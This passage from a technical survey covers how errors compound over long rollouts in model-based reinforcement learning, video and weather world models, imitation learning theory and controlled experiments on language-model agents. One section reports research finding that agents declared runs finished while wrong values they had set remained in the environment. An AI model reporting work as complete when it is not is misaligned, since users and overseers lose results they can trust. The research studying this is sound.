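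The experiments also covered three simulated robot tasks (balancing a pole, reaching with an arm and flying a drone) and recordings from a real 27-gram drone and a real four-legged robot. No type of model was best on every system. On the real drone, predictions were more accurate with a longer time between steps, even though the same number of steps then covered more time. The system's dynamics affected compounding error more than the choice of model did. The growth factor of an agent's run may likewise depend more on the task than on the language model, so two agents' growth factors are comparable only when measured on the same tasks.

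### Longer rollouts since 2025

Rollouts have become much longer, largely because researchers now use the model's uncertainty to decide when to stop them. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) did this with a maximum of 10 steps, and Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) raised the maximum to 100 in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

The Infoprop method separates randomness that more data cannot remove, like that of a die roll, from disagreement among the networks of an ensemble, which usually means that data are missing. Older methods pick a random network at each step, which mixes this disagreement into the rollout as if it were real randomness. Infoprop estimates the disagreement and removes its effect from the spread of predicted states. It stops a rollout if the uncertainty of a single step exceeds the 99th percentile for real data, or if the total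 since the start exceeds a second limit.

The limit on the total addresses a weakness of adaptive step-size control, which checks only the local error. But the total is a plain sum, with no factor for steps that magnify earlier errors, so it works best for systems with L close to 1. The derivation also assumes that the model has no systematic bias, so neither limit would stop a rollout because of an error that all the networks share.

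On Hopper, Infoprop's predictions stayed close to the real distribution for up to 100 steps, while MBPO's had spread widely after 11. Policies trained with Infoprop did at least as well as those from the 2024 method on several tasks, but learning was unstable on a simulated humanoid. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the component that estimates future rewards overfits to the generated data, so better rollouts do not always produce a better policy.

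In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) removed the fixed cap on rollout length in offline reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from a fixed data set and cannot try new actions. They used 100 networks and stopped a rollout only when the networks disagreed more than they did anywhere in the data. In 21 of 23 tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

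Stopping rollouts earlier, by setting the threshold at the 90th percentile of disagreement instead of the maximum, cut the average score on 12 movement tasks from 80.1 to 22.5. This happened because shorter rollouts rely more on the estimate of all later rewards that is added at the end, which has a weight of γᴴ after H steps. With γ = 0.99, that weight is 95% after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512. In offline learning, the estimate is often far too high for actions missing from the data. MBPO could use short rollouts partly because it kept collecting real data, which exposes an overestimate once the policy acts on it.

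Long rollouts therefore reduce one error but increase compounding. To limit the compounding, Ni and colleagues rescale the network's internal values at every step, which caps how far one prediction can move the state. In their example, predicted states exploded after about ten steps without this cap and stayed bounded with it. Even so, the best earlier method averaged 83.6 on the same movement tasks, and on mazes with a simulated ant their method scored only 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best model-based competitor.

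Another way to limit compounding error is to make fewer predictions. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) proposes predicting the result of several actions at once. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) applies this idea to large data sets and reports rollouts of more than 100 steps. With ten actions per prediction, a 100-step rollout needs only ten predictions. As with larger steps in numerical integration, this helps only if one ten-action prediction is more accurate than ten single-action predictions made in sequence.

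Training can also feed a model its own outputs, so that it learns from the kind of input it will receive in a rollout. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) compares ways of doing this for a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal-D. The adaptive version stops a training rollout when the outputs of five prediction heads differ too much, so rollouts lengthen as the model improves. The errors below are in standard deviations of the data.

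| Length of training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Cumulative rollout steps in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 8 after warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Always 32 after warm-up | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| RWM-U, an earlier method | 0.321 | 0.419 | 4,800 |
| Adaptive | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The model trained on 8-step rollouts was the most accurate over 32 steps but the least accurate over 160, so anyone who chose a model by the shorter test would have picked the worst one for long forecasts. The adaptive version was the most accurate over 160 steps and used 72% fewer rollout steps in training than the version fixed at 32 steps. Its error rose by only about a third when the forecast became five times as long, far from exponential growth.

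### Video world models and drift

Video world models predict images instead of a short list of measurements. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) built one for Minecraft called Dreamer 4. They trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded play, then improved a policy inside the model without access to the game.

Several design choices limit the build-up of errors. During training, the model receives earlier frames with added noise, and in a rollout it slightly corrupts its own past frames, so that small flaws in them matter less. It also predicts clean images directly, because the usual method of predicting the difference between an image and noise caused subtle errors that accumulated over long videos. Rollouts for training the policy start from recorded play, just as MBPO's start from real states.

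To test Dreamer 4, people tried to complete 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat. They succeeded in 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model, Oasis. After a player had placed a few blocks, Oasis often filled in large structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4 still drifts in less obvious ways. For example, items in a player's inventory sometimes change. Its context covers only the last 9.6 seconds, so if a player looks away from something for longer than that, the model has no record of it. Dreamer 4 can generate sharp images for any length of time, but they may stop being consistent with what it showed earlier.

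In the real game, the trained policy obtained an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 hour-long episodes and a diamond in 0.7%. People need about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to find a diamond. The policy sometimes found one because it received real images at every step, so it did not have to rely on a 24,000-step prediction.

### Learned weather models and the butterfly effect

Most of these experiments measure how far predictions end up from reality, not whether small differences between states grow at the right rate. Learned weather models can be tested for this because theory and physics-based simulations give an independent estimate of the growth rate. Tiny disturbances should grow very fast at first and then spread to larger scales, which limits how far ahead the weather can be forecast, as Lorenz described in 1969.

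In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) ran the learned weather model Pangu-Weather from almost identical starting states. The differences grew very slowly, with no fast initial growth. According to a University of Munich summary, the model would significantly overestimate how predictable the atmosphere is. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather's first step strongly damps random disturbances, which then take about four days to regain their original size.

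In a follow-up study, *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) examined several models, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no accelerated growth of disturbances, and others showed it only because of numerical noise. In physics-based simulations, by contrast, disturbances start in storm clouds and, according to Selz and Craig, reach even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. A realistic growth rate therefore doesn't establish that a model reproduces the effect, because the growth may come from the wrong source. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) notes that such studies have mainly examined deterministic models, which produce a single forecast from each starting state.

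*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) questions whether the missing growth is a fault. When Pangu-Weather runs in 24-hour steps, small disturbances all grow slowly at the same rate. When it runs in one-hour steps, they grow quickly and the smallest scales fill up first, much as in a physics-based model, but the forecasts are worse. The paper argues that physics-based models also have faults, so disagreement with them does not prove a learned model wrong. It does not claim that the hourly version's fast growth is the real butterfly effect.

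This objection is fair if the goal is a good single forecast. Suppose a storm will pass either 100 km north or 100 km south of a city, and nobody can tell which. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is a weak, smeared-out storm over both places, although that will never happen. Nearly identical starting states then lead to nearly identical forecasts, because the model has averaged away the details that would separate them. The model's failure to amplify very small errors also hardly affects daily forecasts, because today's measurement errors are much larger.

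But damping is a fault if anyone uses the model to judge how uncertain a forecast is. In the earlier thermometer example, errors double between updates, the thermometer is typically off by 1 degree, and the best estimate gives the reading 75% of the weight. Now suppose the forecaster relies on a model with too much damping and believes the forecast is typically off by only 0.5 degrees. The same formula gives the reading a weight of 20%. Each update leaves 80% of the old error, which doubles before the next one, so the error grows by 60% per cycle even though a good reading arrives every time.

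Training a model on its own outputs might encourage this fault. When a prediction drifts from the recorded run, the training target is still the next recorded state, so the model learns to return to the recorded path even if the real system would have moved further away. A low error over 160 steps, like that of Zymla and colleagues, does not rule this out. Testing for it would also require comparing how two nearby states separate in the model and in the real system.

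### What carries over to agents

An agent with real tools is in a better position than a simulator running alone because it receives actual output after each command, much as MBPO returns to a real state after a short rollout. Error figures for 100-step rollouts are therefore poor estimates of the error over 100 steps of agent work. They apply more directly to plans, since an agent that writes a thirty-step plan before running anything predicts each state from its last prediction. Checking the real state when several independent predictions disagree could limit the accumulated error.

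Observations also correct only errors in the things they cover. Until some output gives information about the misread dates, the sales agent is still in a rollout with respect to them.

The weather models also suggest a control for experiments that plant errors in an agent's notes. If a false note hardly changes the agent's final report, the agent may have corrected the error, or it may be ignoring its notes, like the model that always predicts zero. A researcher can tell these apart by also adding a correct update, such as a new sales figure, and checking whether the report reflects it.

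Errors are worse for agents in one respect, because an agent's mistakes change its files and databases, while a wrong prediction in a simulator leaves the real robot where it was. The agent's next observation may then accurately describe a state that is already wrong, and perhaps unlike anything in its training. Whether the agent recovers depends on how well it acts in states that its own mistakes have created.

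## Imitation learning: small policy errors in a feedback loop

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert, such as a human driver or a stronger program. The simplest method, behavior cloning, records the expert's action in each state and trains the policy to predict it, much like training a program to label photographs. Unlike a wrong label, though, a wrong action changes the next input, because it changes the state the policy reaches.

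Suppose a policy learns from a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane. A slight steering error moves the car towards the edge, and the recordings contain no example of steering back from there. The policy is then more likely to make another error, which may take the car further out. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for this change in the states the policy visits. Learned simulators have the same problem when they run on their own predictions.

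### From quadratic to linear growth

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each of which costs at most 1 if it goes wrong. Let ε be the learner's average chance of choosing a wrong action in states that the expert visits, and ε(t) the chance at step t. Until its first mistake, the learner is in exactly those states, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε(t). In the worst case, every later step then goes wrong too, at a total cost of at most T. Adding up all steps gives

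extra cost ≤ T (ε(1) + ε(2) + … + ε(T)) = T²ε.

With ε = 0.001, the limit is 0.1 for 10 steps and 10 for 100 steps.

Some tasks show this growth. Suppose a learner has to repeat a yes-or-no signal that never changes, and at each step it copies its own previous output, with a 0.1% chance of flipping it. An error persists until another flip corrects it. The expected number of wrong outputs is about 0.055 in 10 steps and 4.7 in 100, so a task ten times as long has 86 times as many errors. If the learner copied the true signal at each step, with the same chance of flipping it, it would average 0.1 errors in 100 steps.

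Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed how to get linear growth when mistakes are recoverable. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine runs in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes. Raising t by one changes only who acts at one step, and it raises the cost only if the learner's action there differs from the expert's. The increase is then at most u. Going from t = 0 to t = T, one step at a time, gives

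extra cost ≤ uTε,

where ε is now the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits. With u = 5 and ε = 0.001, the limit for 100 steps is 0.5 instead of 10.

Behavior cloning does not keep this ε small, because it trains only on the expert's states. The DAgger algorithm (short for Dataset Aggregation) collects the missing data. It runs the current policy, asks the expert for the right action in every state the policy reached, adds the answers to all earlier data and trains a new policy. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has a low error rate in its own states, provided that a single policy can fit all the collected data. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*

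The linear bound is no better than the quadratic one if u is as large as T. In the copying task, an expert who sees only the learner's last output would also copy a wrong value, so u grows with T. But an expert who can still read the original signal would recover immediately.

### When longer tasks need no more demonstrations

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, questioned whether behavior cloning really needs the expert's corrections. Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues instead ask how the learner's loss depends on the number of recorded runs, n, if training uses the logarithmic loss. For one run, this loss is

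−(ln π(a₁|x₁) + ln π(a₂|x₂) + … + ln π(a_T|x_T)),

where π(a|x) is the probability that the policy chooses the expert's action a in state x. Minimizing it means maximizing the probability of reproducing whole runs.

The chance that a learned policy departs from the expert during a run need not grow with the run's length. Suppose training chooses among 1,000 deterministic policies, one of which is the expert's. A single mismatch with a recording makes the logarithmic loss infinite, so the learner must choose a policy that reproduces every recording exactly. A policy that would depart from the expert in a share p of runs matches all n recordings with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 recordings, one can be 95% sure that the chosen policy departs from the expert in at most 1% of runs, whether a run has 10 steps or 10,000.

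If the total reward has a fixed range, the learner's loss does not depend on task length. If every step carries its own reward, the loss grows linearly, as it does with DAgger, but the learner needs no corrections. The result also requires using the same policy at every step. If the learner instead chooses separately among 1,000 candidates at each of 100 steps, there are so many combinations that the 1% limit rises to about 50%. If the expert acts partly at random and every step carries a reward, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable in a sense similar to Ross and colleagues'.

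In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game *BeamRider*, the gap between learner and expert did not grow with task length when total reward was on the same scale. Results for text generation were similar, though less clear-cut. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, corrections like DAgger's cannot improve on the logarithmic loss in the worst case, but they expect corrections to help in practice, for reasons current theory captures poorly.

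This kind of guarantee makes departures from the expert rare, but the bound still allows the learner to lose the entire reward after its first departure.

### Continuous actions

A robot's action is usually a number, such as a force or a steering angle, and a learner almost never reproduces it exactly. In the argument above, an angle of 12.301 degrees instead of 12.3 counts as a departure, even though it is an excellent prediction. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) therefore examines whether small numerical errors stay small.

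They assume a very favorable system. The state follows x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), where u(t) is the action, and f is unknown to the learner. The system is exponentially stable if, for any two starting states and any two sequences of actions, the distance between the resulting states after t steps is at most

C ρᵗ (initial distance) + the sum over k = 1, …, t of C ρᵗ⁻ᵏ (difference between the actions at step k),

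with ρ below 1. This is contraction, with a constant C that allows some growth at first. In the main result, this holds both for the system alone and for the system under the expert's control.

Even so, Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of such problems in which errors grow exponentially. A learner can predict the expert's actions on recorded runs with a small error ε, which falls as recordings are added. But when the learner acts for itself for T steps, its loss on at least one problem in the family is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀε, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

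The result covers all "simple" policies. A simple policy depends only on the current state, its average action changes smoothly with the state, and any randomness in its actions has the same distribution in every state. The result holds however the policy was trained, as long as the learner has no further contact with the expert or the system. It therefore also applies to offline reinforcement learning, even if the learner knows the reward for each action. For a wider class of random policies, a weaker result holds, in which large errors may be rare.

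If the system is unstable without the expert's control, as a bicycle is without its rider, the factor becomes 2ᵀ. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 then reaches 1 in about ten steps. If the state has enough dimensions, this holds for every learner, even one that remembers the whole run, so a better training method using the same kind of recordings can't solve the worst case.

### Why a stable expert does not make a stable learner

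The main construction uses two systems that look the same in the recordings. Each has a state of two numbers, p and q, and the policy adds an action to each. With one choice of the paper's parameter, the first system follows

p(t+1) = 1.2 p(t) + 0.3 q(t) + u(t),

q(t+1) = −0.3 p(t) + 0.6 q(t) + v(t),

and the second follows

p(t+1) = −0.95 p(t) + 0.3 q(t) + u(t),

q(t+1) = 0.6 q(t) + v(t).

Both systems are stable if the policy does nothing. In the first, p would grow by 20% per step on its own, but its link with q counteracts that growth.

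Each expert brings p to zero in one step, using u = −1.2p − 0.3q in the first system and u = 0.95p − 0.3q in the second. In the relevant recordings, p starts at zero and stays there, so both experts appear to follow u = −0.3q, and q shrinks by 40% per step in both systems.

A learner that copies this rule cancels the effect of q on p, which is what kept p under control in the first system. It also has to choose how to react to p, which no recording shows. If it adds a·p to the action, each step multiplies an error in p by 1.2 + a in the first system and by a − 0.95 in the second. Setting a = −0.125 minimizes the worst-case growth, with factors of 1.075 and −1.075, but errors still grow about 1,400-fold in 100 steps in both systems. The first expert's reaction, a = −1.2, removes an error in one step in the first system but multiplies it by −2.15 at each step in the second.

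Each expert stabilizes its own system, but the learner does not know which system it is in. If it knew f, it could consider only policies that keep that system stable. Doing nothing would also keep the system stable, but it would not imitate the expert. In a simulation of the full construction, which uses a more complicated system, random actions did better than every learned policy. As training continued, the learned policies performed worse when run, even as their error on held-out recordings fell.

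This construction fails if a policy violates any of the three restrictions on simple policies. For example, a policy with memory could tell the two systems apart by letting p change for one step and checking whether its sign flips.

A language agent could learn a similarly incomplete habit. Suppose it trains on recordings of an analyst who always turns off a program's automatic date check and inspects the dates by eye. If no recording contains a wrong date, the agent learns to turn off the check but not how the analyst would handle a wrong date.

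### Acting in sequences and adding noise

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two remedies that roboticists already use. With action chunking, the policy predicts several actions at once and the robot carries them out without observing the states in between. This helps in the example above, though it may seem to contradict the usual advice to correct often, because errors there grow when the learner reacts to the state. A fixed sequence of actions does not react to q, so the link that pulls p back keeps working and the system damps the error by itself.

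The sequence has to be long enough. In the first system, an error of 1 in p initially rises to about 1.6 and falls below 1 only after 19 steps. Zhang and colleagues prove that with sufficiently long sequences, the error over a run is at most a constant times the error on the recordings, however long the run. The required length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system and the policy. The proof assumes that the system is stable without feedback and that the policy would be stable in the learner's model of the system, even if that model is wrong. The robot must also carry out the sequence, because predicting many actions but using only the first does not help.

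They tested this on a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. Executing somewhat longer sequences of actions greatly improved the success rate, while the number of actions predicted mattered less. The arm's low-level controller moved it to each requested position, so the system that the policy controlled was stable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

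The second remedy is to add small random noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations. The system receives the noisy action, but the recording keeps the one the expert intended. In the two-system example, the noise would push p away from zero, and the recordings would show how the expert brings it back. If the expert stabilizes the system, and both the system and the policies are smooth, the error grows at most linearly with the length of the run, even when the system is unstable without feedback.

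If the recordings contain the noisy actions instead of the intended ones, the learner copies the noise. On HalfCheetah, this was catastrophic at a noise level where recording the intended actions still improved performance. Some runs must also be free of noise, because noise shifts the path in a nonlinear system, so a policy trained only on noisy runs may be inaccurate on the normal path. With enough noise, the method did about as well as DAgger on HalfCheetah, although it collects all its data once and doesn't require observing the learner's mistakes.

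### How much of the benefit comes from compounding error

Action chunking may also help policies handle the pauses and unrecorded plans in human demonstrations. Suppose a person waits ten steps before gripping a table leg. A policy that receives only the last two images can't distinguish one step of waiting from nine, so it may wait much too long. If it commits to a 15-step sequence just before the pause, that sequence can cover the whole wait and the start of the grip.

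Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested this explanation on four simulated tasks. All policies predicted 15 actions, and the researchers varied how many the robot carried out before observing again. Policies trained on human demonstrations did best with an intermediate number, while those trained on demonstrations from programs or policies that acted only on what the learner could also see did best when the robot observed after every action. When the researchers added pauses and hidden plans to such a program on a furniture-assembly task, an intermediate number was again best for policies trained on its demonstrations.

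They used the furniture task to test how much compounding error contributes. If it were the main reason for long sequences, remedies for it should favor shorter ones:

| What changed | Effect on the best number of actions |
|---|---|
| Only 100 demonstrations, from a program without hidden plans | Best number was 4 instead of 1 |
| From 200 to 1,000 demonstrations | Slight shift towards fewer actions |
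| Three rounds of 40 expert corrections, program without hidden plans | Slight shift towards fewer actions |
| Three rounds of 40 expert corrections, program with hidden plans | No noticeable shift |
| Noise during demonstrations, program with hidden plans | No clear shift |

So compounding error mattered most when data were scarce. Zeng and colleagues suspect that this also explains why Zhang and colleagues, who trained on 100 runs or fewer in the tool task, got a different result. But Zeng and colleagues compared the remedies on only one task, and their noise experiment was biased in both directions. The table also shows which sequence length was best, not the total harm from compounding error, and some remedies raised success rates without changing the best length.

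Giving the policy a longer memory addressed the problem of hidden plans more directly. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with hidden plans, policies that saw 12 to 20 images and executed fewer than four predicted actions at a time succeeded in up to 93.2% of attempts. The best policy that saw two images executed six actions at a time and succeeded in 90.6%. On a real robot shaking a single pill out of a bottle, a policy with two images and eight actions succeeded in 75% of attempts, and one with eight images and two actions succeeded in 90%, but with only 20 attempts each the difference could be due to chance. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) also matched the performance of chunking without using it explicitly, in simulation and on real robots.

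### What changes when actions are words

Language agents choose among discrete tokens, so they can reproduce an expert's action exactly, and the 1.05ᵀ result does not apply to them directly. Most also remember earlier steps, which simple policies do not. The more favorable analysis by Foster and colleagues, who treat text generation as a form of imitation, therefore fits language agents better.

But errors can persist even when actions are discrete. The copying task has only two possible outputs, yet its errors grow with the square of its length. An agent's files can carry an error forward, as the previous output does in the copying task. Once the sales agent has written the wrong date format in its notes, each later script that follows the notes repeats the error.

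Foster and colleagues' guarantee also applies only to tasks like those in the recordings, and it requires the expert's policy to be among the candidates. A programmer may fix a bug because of a conversation the agent never saw, and then no policy based on the agent's context can match the programmer exactly. If a new task regularly leads the agent away from anything an expert has recorded, the agent's losses depend on recoverability, which adding demonstrations does not change.

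Some agents also use language to control continuous quantities. The stock-keeping agent writes its orders in digits, but an order of 21 units instead of 20 is still a small numerical error in a feedback loop. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that rounding continuous actions to a fixed set of values introduces an error that can grow exponentially.

For agents too, the remedies need different conditions. A coding agent that writes ten commands into one script and runs them without reading the output in between is using something like action chunking. Zhang and colleagues' argument for chunking applies only where the environment damps errors on its own, as the robot arm's controller does. A file with the wrong dates stays wrong until someone corrects it, so the error's growth factor is at best 1, and delaying the check doesn't help. Long scripts may still help an agent stick to a plan, but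 a better record of the plan could do the same without delaying corrections.

Adding noise to demonstrations carries over more easily. One could introduce wrong date formats or delete files at random in an expert's working folder and record the repairs, along with some undisturbed runs. The introduced mistakes should resemble those that agents make, because random noise is not especially likely to produce the errors that would spread furthest. DAgger avoids this problem by starting from the agent's own runs, and training language models to recover from their own mistakes uses the same idea. But DAgger requires an expert who can say what to do next in a folder with twelve faulty files, which may take far longer than doing the task correctly from the beginning.

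## Controlled experiments on language models over many steps

When an agent makes more mistakes late in a run, an ordinary transcript doesn't show why. Its earlier mistakes may have misled it, its context may have become too long to use well, or the later steps may be harder. Experimenters can separate these causes by making every step equally easy and inserting mistakes into the model's history.

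### A long task made of easy steps

Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the result. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the right answers are 88 and then 57. The model is given all the knowledge and the plan it needs, so any mistake must come from carrying out the plan.

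They recorded task accuracy, the share of runs with no mistake so far, and turn accuracy, the share of turns in which the total changes by the right amount. Turn accuracy reflects only the one-step error, because a turn can count as correct even if the previous total was wrong. If a model correctly adds a number to a total that is 5 too high, the new total is also 5 too high, so old errors have a growth factor of 1.

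The main tests used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect in the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce a similar result, but the models' accuracy fell as the runs went on.

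Over long runs, the models looked up numbers and added two given numbers almost perfectly. When they received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy fell slowly. Most of the difficulty came from looking up numbers and keeping the total at the same time.

### Planted errors

To find out why turn accuracy falls, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and varied the share that were wrong. When all the earlier answers are right, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from the longer context. Context length at turn 100 is the same for every history, so any further drop when some earlier answers are wrong must come from those errors.

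Both length and self-conditioning reduced accuracy. Self-conditioning is a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones. Three much larger models, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, so their size had nearly removed the effect of length. But they also became less accurate as the share of planted errors in their history rose.

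This is probably because models learn mainly by predicting how a text continues, and a list of wrong totals most plausibly continues with another wrong total. The same ability helps the model follow good examples from a user.

How much harm self-conditioning does depends on how steeply the error rate rises. Suppose a turn goes wrong with probability

a + b s,

where s is the share of earlier turns that went wrong. If b is below 1, this share settles at a/(1 − b) in the long run. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.5, the model ends up making mistakes in 2% of turns instead of 1%, which is worse but not a collapse. Early mistakes do the most damage because they make up a large share of a short history. With b = 0.5, a mistake in the first turn leads to about 11 wrong turns by turn 100, including itself, while a mistake in turn 50 leads to only 1.4. A graph of accuracy against the share of planted errors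 would give an estimate of b.

Here the one-step error ε depends on the run's history, whereas the basic recurrence treats it as fixed. An early error can therefore have lasting effects even when the growth factor L is 1.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) used controlled edits to show that mistakes earlier in a long written answer make later ones more likely. The correctness of the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as that of its last ten items. Accuracy also fell as the answer got longer, even when the share of correct items stayed the same.

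### Thinking models

Thinking models learn through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, the accuracy of Qwen3's thinking models at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. One possible reason is that this training rewards right answers instead of likely continuations. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each turn afresh. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

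Asking ordinary Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not stop them from conditioning on their errors when the history contained computer-generated reasoning. Such histories are hard to construct because changing only the answer makes it contradict the reasoning before it, and the test then measures how the model handles contradictions.

Thinking also allowed models to do much more in a single turn. Without it, even very large models could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. GPT-5 with thinking added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet added 432. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result implies about one mistake in 10,000 additions. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

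The result for thinking models comes from one family of models and a task that makes recovery unusually easy. All the words and their numbers stay in the context, so a model can always ignore the old total and add everything up again. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, also point out that the planted histories were not connected to an environment. Thinking afresh may help an agent ignore a false note, but it doesn't repair files the agent has already damaged.

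Newer models still do worse on tasks with more steps. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark where models write code for simulated 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra's score on one type of task fell by roughly four fifths between short tasks and those with 13 steps. The same model declined least when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. These results are not evidence of self-conditioning, because the benchmark includes no deliberately planted errors and connecting 13 steps may be harder than connecting three.

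Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, on a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to increase a counter, copy a code, add two numbers and recognise whether it had seen the record before. In 8,000 steps it never got the counter wrong, but its error rate in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. For records last seen 5 or 40 steps earlier, it missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 afterwards, so recognising duplicates at those distances had not become harder. The rise came from records last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could appear only late in the run, and from new records that the model mistook for old ones. The model had more to remember, which can raise the error rate even if earlier mistakes have no influence, so the two causes are easy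 to confuse.

Serval then changed one counter in the history so that it was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the counter was still exactly 10 too high when checked 16 to 20 steps later, so the measured growth factor was 1. When a block of irrelevant text came before each record, the model lost its perfect accuracy and the counter failed in every run.

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by searching existing descriptions of failed agent runs. They estimate that about 20% of failures in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world) resemble self-conditioning. These figures are weak evidence, because an agent can repeat a mistake without being influenced by the earlier one. For example, it may misread ambiguous instructions the same way every time.

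### The implied state and the true state

Errors in a running total are easy to measure, but most agents' tasks also involve databases, rules and plans. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, tried to measure accumulated error in such tasks, including logic puzzles, customer service, household tasks and questions that require several documents.

At every step, a fixed procedure infers from the transcript what the agent's behavior implies about the task. It considers up to seven things, including progress, beliefs about the environment, compliance with rules and the next planned step. A second procedure works out the true state from sources such as the simulator's log or the database. With d(k) as the difference in component k and w(k) as its weight, the error is

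e = √(w(1) d(1)² + w(2) d(2)² + …),

where the weights add up to 1. Suppose the sales agent is right about its progress and the rules but completely wrong about the dates, and all three have equal weight. Its error is then √(1/3), or 0.58. This gives a distance between states for tasks that have no natural one, but the result depends on the chosen weights and on how well the procedure interprets the transcript.

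Song and Cai found that agents often continue to take valid actions after their picture of the task has become wrong. They measure this gap by scoring each action 1 if valid and 0 if invalid, then subtracting the accuracy of the implied state, 1 − e. On GAIA, the gap reached 0.857 at steps where the agent drew an intermediate conclusion, so the implied state at those steps was at most about 14% accurate on average.

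Pakhomov and colleagues report a similar result with a simpler measure. In 393 of 1,074 runs that an agent had declared finished, the environment contained a wrong value that the agent had set and a tool had confirmed. A tool's confirmation shows only that the action took place.

Errors also came in clusters. In the customer-service task, a model in which each step fails independently at the observed average error rate produced too few long bursts of errors. A two-state chain of the kind described earlier, in which a bad state tends to persist, did better. In the household tasks, the chance of leaving a wrong state was 0.97 and the chance of leaving a successful one was 0.82. If these are chances per step, the agent is in a successful state only about 54% of the time, because it usually leaves that state soon after recovering.

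Song and Cai also tested whether stress predicts failure. In the puzzle, they deliberately raised the pressure on the agent, and the amount of pressure predicted collapse with an AUROC of 0.979. This is the probability that a randomly chosen run that collapsed had a higher stress value than one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In the customer-service task, they used naturally occurring signs of stress early in a run to predict later errors, and the AUROC was only 0.616. If stress is normally distributed in both groups, mean stress differs between them by 2.9 standard deviations in the puzzle and 0.4 in customer service.

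The first figure shows that enough pressure can make an agent fail, but it is weak evidence about ordinary runs. Experimenters can choose widely spaced pressure levels, which makes collapse easy to predict, while natural stress may vary much less. The two figures also come from different tasks. In customer service, task difficulty predicted errors about as well as stress did, and adding stress as a second predictor improved the prediction only slightly.

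### Power laws, criticality and weak chaos

Song and Cai interpret these errors through self-organized criticality. The standard example is a sandpile that grows one grain at a time. Most grains cause little movement, but a few set off avalanches, and the pile keeps returning to a slope at which avalanches of all sizes occur. Avalanche sizes follow a power law: the frequency of size s is proportional to s^(−c), so there is no typical size. For agents, an avalanche is a run of consecutive steps in which the error e stays above a threshold, and its size is the sum of those errors.

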